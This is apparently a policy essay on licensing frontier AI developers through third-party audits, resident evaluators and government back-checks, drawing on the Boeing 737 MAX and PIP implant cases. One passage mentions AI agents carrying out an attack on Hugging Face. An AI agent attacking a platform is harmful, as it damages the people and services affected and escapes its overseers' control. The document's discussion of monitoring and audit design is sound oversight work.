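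A license can also require a new audit after a material change. The authority would have to define "material," because a developer may make hundreds of small changes a month. Reasonable triggers include a new model, a new tool, a weaker filter, a new site that holds weights and a serious incident. If a trigger is numerical, the developer should measure the change from the version the auditor examined. Suppose the license requires a new audit when the model's score on a hacking test rises by five points. If the developer compared each update only with the previous one, six updates that each added two points would raise the score by 12 without triggering an audit. If it compared them with the audited version, the third update would trigger one.

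Continuous monitoring would catch changes that the developer forgets to report or prefers not to. Software could compute a digital fingerprint of the deployed model files every night and compare it with the one the auditor recorded. A mismatch would show that something had changed, but someone would still have to check whether the change was dangerous. If the software monitored 200 settings, and each gave a false alarm on one day in 1,000, the authority would get about one false alarm every five days, which a small team could handle.

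When audit reports expire automatically, the developer must bring new evidence or lose a permission, so the authority does not have to gather evidence and reopen the case when it suspects a report is out of date. A shortage of auditors would be a problem, since a report might expire in June when no auditor is free until August. The authority could grant a short extension to developers that applied on time. It could also let them keep running the audited version during the gap but forbid new releases, which would be much less disruptive than a shutdown.

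### Boeing's 737 MAX

An authority can keep the legal power to decide but hand most of the checking to others, as the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) did with the Boeing 737 MAX. The FAA must certify every new American airliner, and it authorizes some of the manufacturer's employees to do much of the work on its behalf. Boeing had about 1,500 of these representatives when it developed the 737 MAX, and an FAA office of fewer than 50 people oversaw them. According to the Transportation Department's inspector general, the FAA at first delegated 28 of the aircraft's 87 certification plans to Boeing, and by November 2016 it had delegated 79 of 91.

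The FAA certified the first 737 MAX on March 8, 2017, by amending an older certificate. The House Transportation Committee's *The Boeing 737 MAX Aircraft* (2020) notes that the MAX was the 12th derivative of the 737. Two of the aircraft crashed within five months in 2018 and 2019, killing 346 people. In both crashes, software called MCAS repeatedly pushed the nose down because of a faulty reading from a single sensor.

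Part of the problem was an outdated conclusion. Boeing's early safety analysis described software that could move the horizontal tail by up to 0.6 degrees at a time, but Boeing raised that limit to 2.5 degrees after flight tests. FAA test pilots knew about the change, but key FAA certification engineers and the staff who set pilot training told the inspector general they had not known about it.

In a 2016 survey inside Boeing, 39 percent of the representatives who responded said they had felt undue pressure, and 29 percent worried about what would happen if they reported it. In a 2012 simulator test, a Boeing pilot took more than ten seconds to respond when the software activated wrongly, and judged the result catastrophic. At least four representatives knew of the test, but the FAA did not learn of it before the crashes.

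After an 18-month investigation, the House Transportation Committee's Democratic staff blamed the 737 MAX accidents on Boeing's faulty engineering assumptions, its managers' lack of transparency and "grossly insufficient oversight by the FAA" (House Transportation Committee, *After 18-Month Investigation, Chairs DeFazio and Larsen Release Final Committee Report*, 2020). Republicans on the committee called the report "partisan" (Airline Weekly, *737 MAX Accidents 'Horrific Culmination' of Boeing, FAA Missteps, House Says*), but the inspector general's account of what FAA staff did not know supports much of its criticism.

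Congress changed the system in December 2020. Manufacturers must now disclose safety-critical information to the FAA, and the FAA must approve each representative individually. The law penalizes managers who interfere with these representatives. It also limits delegation of critical design features until the FAA has reviewed the manufacturer's assumptions about how pilots will react.

The FAA kept the representatives because it could not have replaced 1,500 engineers, but it has taken back some of the work. After the crashes, it stopped letting Boeing issue the final safety certificate for each new 737 MAX. In September 2025, it began letting Boeing issue the certificates for some aircraft again in alternate weeks, with FAA inspectors issuing them in the other weeks. This lets the FAA compare the company's inspections with its own and adjust how much it delegates. An AI authority could do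 something similar with a trusted auditor.

The comparison with Boeing's representatives is imperfect because a frontier AI auditor would not be employed by the developer. But a licensing authority could still repeat the FAA's mistake of keeping too few staff who understood the product well enough to notice what the agency was missing.

### The PIP breast implants

To sell a medical device in the EU, a manufacturer typically hires a private certifier, known as a notified body, whose certificate is valid in every member state. Most devices need no approval from a public authority before sale. A clean certificate is therefore close to sufficient evidence for putting a device on sale, and the breast implants of the French company Poly Implant Prothèse (PIP) show the risk of relying on one so heavily.

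PIP filled breast implants with cheap industrial silicone not cleared for human use. Crown Office Chambers' *Success for women affected by PIP implants in recent French Court ruling* reports that up to 400,000 women in as many as 65 countries may have received them. The German certifier TÜV Rheinland had approved PIP's quality system. It maintained that its task was to inspect the manufacturing process, not the implants, according to Medical Xpress' *Court clears German safety body in breast implant scare* (2015). PIP also deceived TÜV Rheinland, which a French criminal court recognized as a victim of the fraud, according to Citeline's *French Supreme Court Finalizes PIP Fraud Rulings And Executive Sentencings*.

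Civil courts disagreed about whether the certifier, TÜV Rheinland, was liable. A French court held it liable in 2013, but the appeals court in Aix-en-Provence cleared it in 2015, and hundreds of women had to return their damages. In February 2021 the same appeals court ordered it to pay €3,000 each to more than 13,000 women. The court reasoned that TÜV should have noticed an "obvious discrepancy" between the amount of gel PIP bought from its only authorized supplier and the number of implants it made (DW's *PIP breast implants* (2021)). That May, a Paris court also found negligence but, by TÜV Rheinland's account, dismissed the claims of women who had received implants before September 2006. German courts had rejected liability. The French Supreme Court was still ruling on the dispute in May 2023, 13 years after the fraud came to light.

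Comparing the gel with the implants required only purchase records, not medical expertise. An AI auditor does the same kind of check when comparing a developer's computing records with its list of models. But the EU's Court of Justice held in 2017 that certifiers had no general duty to make unannounced visits, test devices or examine business records, although they had to act on signs that a device did not comply with the rules. A licensing authority that wants such checks should therefore require them explicitly rather than expect a court to impose them later.

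The PIP breast implant case heavily influenced the EU's revision of its medical device rules, according to *EU Court of Justice Clarifies Product Liability for Notified Bodies* (Mezher, 2017). Certifiers must now visit manufacturers unannounced at least once every five years and test samples of the product, though manufacturers still choose and pay their certifiers.

### Four ways to use an attestation

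An authority can give an audit report much more or much less influence over its decision. The table compares four designs.

| Design | What the authority does with a clean report | Similar arrangement | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sufficient proof | Grants the license | EU device certificates | A lenient or deceived auditor in effect grants the license |
| One necessary item | Weighs it with other evidence | Approval before release under the MONITOR Act | Busy officials may rely on it anyway |
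| Government back-checks | Repeats a sample of the tests, then decides | The Gujarat pollution experiment | Catches only errors within the audit's scope |
| Direct testing or resident auditors | Adds it to what its own evaluators found | The SAFE AI Act; California's AB 1 | Needs scarce experts, who may grow close to the company |

A regulator can save time and money by treating an audit report as sufficient evidence. This might be acceptable for routine matters, such as whether former employees lose access, but in the main licensing decision it gives every developer a reason to look for the most lenient auditor.

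Making the report necessary but not sufficient for a license avoids this in principle, but the FAA also had the final say in law. An authority can start accepting every clean report if its staff are short of time. Outsiders could check for this by counting how often the authority refuses a license or adds conditions despite a clean report. If it never does so in five years, its own review is probably a formality.

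Back-checks, in which government staff repeat a random sample of an auditor's tests, need few people. Suppose an auditor reports on 60 tests and gets five of them wrong. If staff repeat 12, they have a 69 percent chance of including at least one of the five. An auditor who knows this has a good reason to be careful. But back-checks can't reveal a danger that nobody tested for.

Direct government testing is most useful where the government knows things that private auditors can't, such as classified details of nuclear weapons or the methods of its own hackers. Congress still disagrees about who should do the testing. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) reports that SAFE would place government evaluators inside AI companies to test models before internal or external use, while the MONITOR and FRONTIER Acts rely on private verification organizations. The Commerce Secretary's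 power under SAFE to halt a model by emergency order would take effect almost immediately, but most of the bill's other measures would take effect only after 18 months.

California is also considering resident evaluators. Assemblymember Rebecca Bauer-Kahan's *ASSURE Act AI Safety Standards, Uniform Review, and Enforcement Act* (2026) describes AB 1, a bill introduced on December 7. The state would embed evaluators at developers that spend more than $100 million a year on frontier AI research and development. Developers would have to assess a model for catastrophic risk both before using it internally and before releasing it. They would have to report critical incidents within 24 hours, or within one hour if lives were at imminent risk, and the state's Office of Emergency Services could issue emergency orders. The bill responds partly to the OpenAI agents' attack on Hugging Face, which may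 not have met the reporting threshold in California's current law. Mowshowitz (2026) strongly endorses the bill in *RTFB* but expects fixes to its technical problems, and notes that it would lower the computing threshold to 10²⁵ operations.

Because the state would assign the evaluators, a developer could not choose a lenient one. An evaluator on site would also see a loosened filter on the day it changed, so the evaluator's conclusions would be much less likely to be outdated. But evaluators might come to think like the developer's staff they work beside. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission, which has stationed resident inspectors at nuclear plants since the late 1970s, normally reassigns them within seven years. AI evaluators might need to move after perhaps two years, since they would share offices with people who could offer them a far better-paid job.

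Placing four evaluators at each of the six companies in the White House accord would require a team of 24, which would cost about $11 million a year at AVERI's staffing rate. Recruiting the evaluators would again be harder than funding them.

On balance, an authority would do best to require a clean audit report for a license, recheck part of it, and do its own testing where state secrets are involved. It could reserve resident evaluators for the few companies whose internal models are dangerous before release. It should keep the outside audit at those companies too, because a resident evaluator notices what happens nearby, while an auditor samples the year's records, including those from sites the resident never visits.

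### The case for private verification

Supporters of private verification doubt that governments can hire enough experts or move fast enough to do the verification themselves. Three influential versions of the idea differ in what the government offers and what authority it keeps.

Gillian Hadfield, a legal scholar, and Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, proposed "regulatory markets." The government would set the outcomes it wants, such as a maximum rate of accidents, and license private regulators that compete to achieve them. Every AI company would have to buy oversight from one of them. The government would check whether the regulators met the targets and could withdraw their licenses. Competition should reward whoever finds the cheapest effective method, and officials would not need to know how each method works.

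Judging a private regulator by whether it meets a government target would suit frequent, visible harms, but it works poorly for catastrophes because the government can't observe whether the target is being met. Suppose the target is a yearly chance of catastrophe below one in 10,000 per developer, but the real chance is one in 1,000. Six developers operating for ten years would still have a 94 percent chance of no catastrophe, so the regulator would probably appear to be doing well while allowing ten times the permitted risk.

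Dean Ball, a policy analyst, proposed a voluntary version in which developers that accepted oversight by a government-authorized private body would get protection from some lawsuits over their customers' misuse of models. If the government found the body negligent, it could withdraw the authorization, and the body's clients would lose their protection. This gives developers some reason to prefer a competent overseer. But the protection also removes the pressure those lawsuits would put on developers to be careful, so the public would be worse off if the private body were lenient.

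Fathom, a nonprofit that promotes independent verification organizations, has had the most success with legislators. It says it sponsored California's SB 813 (Fathom, 2026), which Governor Newsom signed on September 9, 2026, together with AB 1405. SB 813 sets criteria for designating verification organizations. AB 1405 requires a state registry of AI auditors by January 1, 2029, after which unregistered people may not carry out covered audits (Xinhua, *California enacts new AI auditing laws*, 2026). OpenAI supported both bills, but the Business Software Alliance, a trade group, objected that California was creating its own auditing regime while national and international standards were still developing. A draft federal bill, the Great American AI Act, would have the federal government license verification organizations, and Virginia has told officials to study the idea.

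Critics make two main replies. The first is that verifiers may be captured, as regulators are when they come to serve the companies they oversee. Private verifiers need clients, and credit ratings and PIP suggest that this can weaken their scrutiny. The pool of experts is also so small that people move easily among governments, companies and outside groups. *Trust but Verify* (Ziosi 2026), a Carnegie Endowment report, describes California's approach of letting companies design their safety practices while the government verifies them. Of the people who worked on the report, one has since joined Anthropic, another has joined California's emergency services office, and Ball, an adviser, has joined OpenAI. None of these moves is improper, but a verifier's staff will know that they could later work for a developer they assess.

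The other reply is that a government needs skilled people to judge whether private verifiers are doing good work, and it will struggle to keep them if all the interesting work happens elsewhere. The FAA's small office at Boeing illustrates this risk. Supporters of private auditing can fairly answer that a government with too few experts would do even worse if it had to test everything itself. Brundage and colleagues favor private auditors partly to avoid relying entirely on government expertise and agility.

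Both sides need a government team that can repeat an auditor's tests, so they disagree less than they appear to. A legislature that funds this team first can safely delegate much of the remaining work. Until the team exists, the legislature will have no independent way to tell whether the private verifiers it licenses are any good.

### A worked application

Suppose Alder, the imaginary developer with the strict framework, applies in October 2028 to train a new model, release it the following spring, and draw 300 megawatts of public power for five years. The authority drafts these conditions.

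| License condition | Evidence it needs | Who supplies it | When the evidence lapses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two named people approve every export of weights | Reasonable assurance on the export log, with a complete list of storage sites | The auditor | After six months, or when a new site opens |
| The weights withstand criminal groups and insiders | An attempt to steal a dummy file | Testers whom the auditor hires; government staff repeat part of it | After a year, or a major network change |
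| Tests for dangerous capabilities finish before internal use | Dated server logs and a rerun of some tests | The auditor | With each new model |
| Safeguards hold on the version for release | Repeated attacks on that exact version | The auditor and government testers | When a filter or tool changes |
| No undeclared training on the powered site | A computing account that matches the electricity meter | Alder and the authority | Every month |
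| Alder reports critical incidents within 24 hours | Incident records, and staff who can speak freely | A resident evaluator | Continuously |

Alder's auditor examined January to June and issued a qualified report because six of the 212 exports had only one signature. The authority reads in the full version that all six came from one research cluster and that none was a complete model. Its staff question the auditor and learn that the cluster opened in May, before Alder had connected it to the approval system.

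The authority allows the training run but bars that cluster from holding the new model until the auditor has retested the cluster. It can't approve the release yet, because there is no finished model to examine. Alder's record so far is a good reason to let it start training, but that record doesn't replace the retest or the examination of the finished model.

The authority should be most cautious about the power supply, since the audit evidence will be out of date long before the five years end. It grants 100 megawatts now and makes the other 200 conditional on two further audits. If it promised all 300 at once, Alder would build a data center that relied on them, and cutting off the supply later would be so costly that a threat to do so would have little credibility.

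In March the auditor and the government testers find that the new model's safeguards meet the condition, provided that the model can't run programs. Two days before release, Alder decides to add a tool that lets the model run programs, so that finding no longer applies. Government staff and the auditor spend a week repeating the tests that the tool could affect, find one new weakness, and let the release go ahead once Alder has fixed it.
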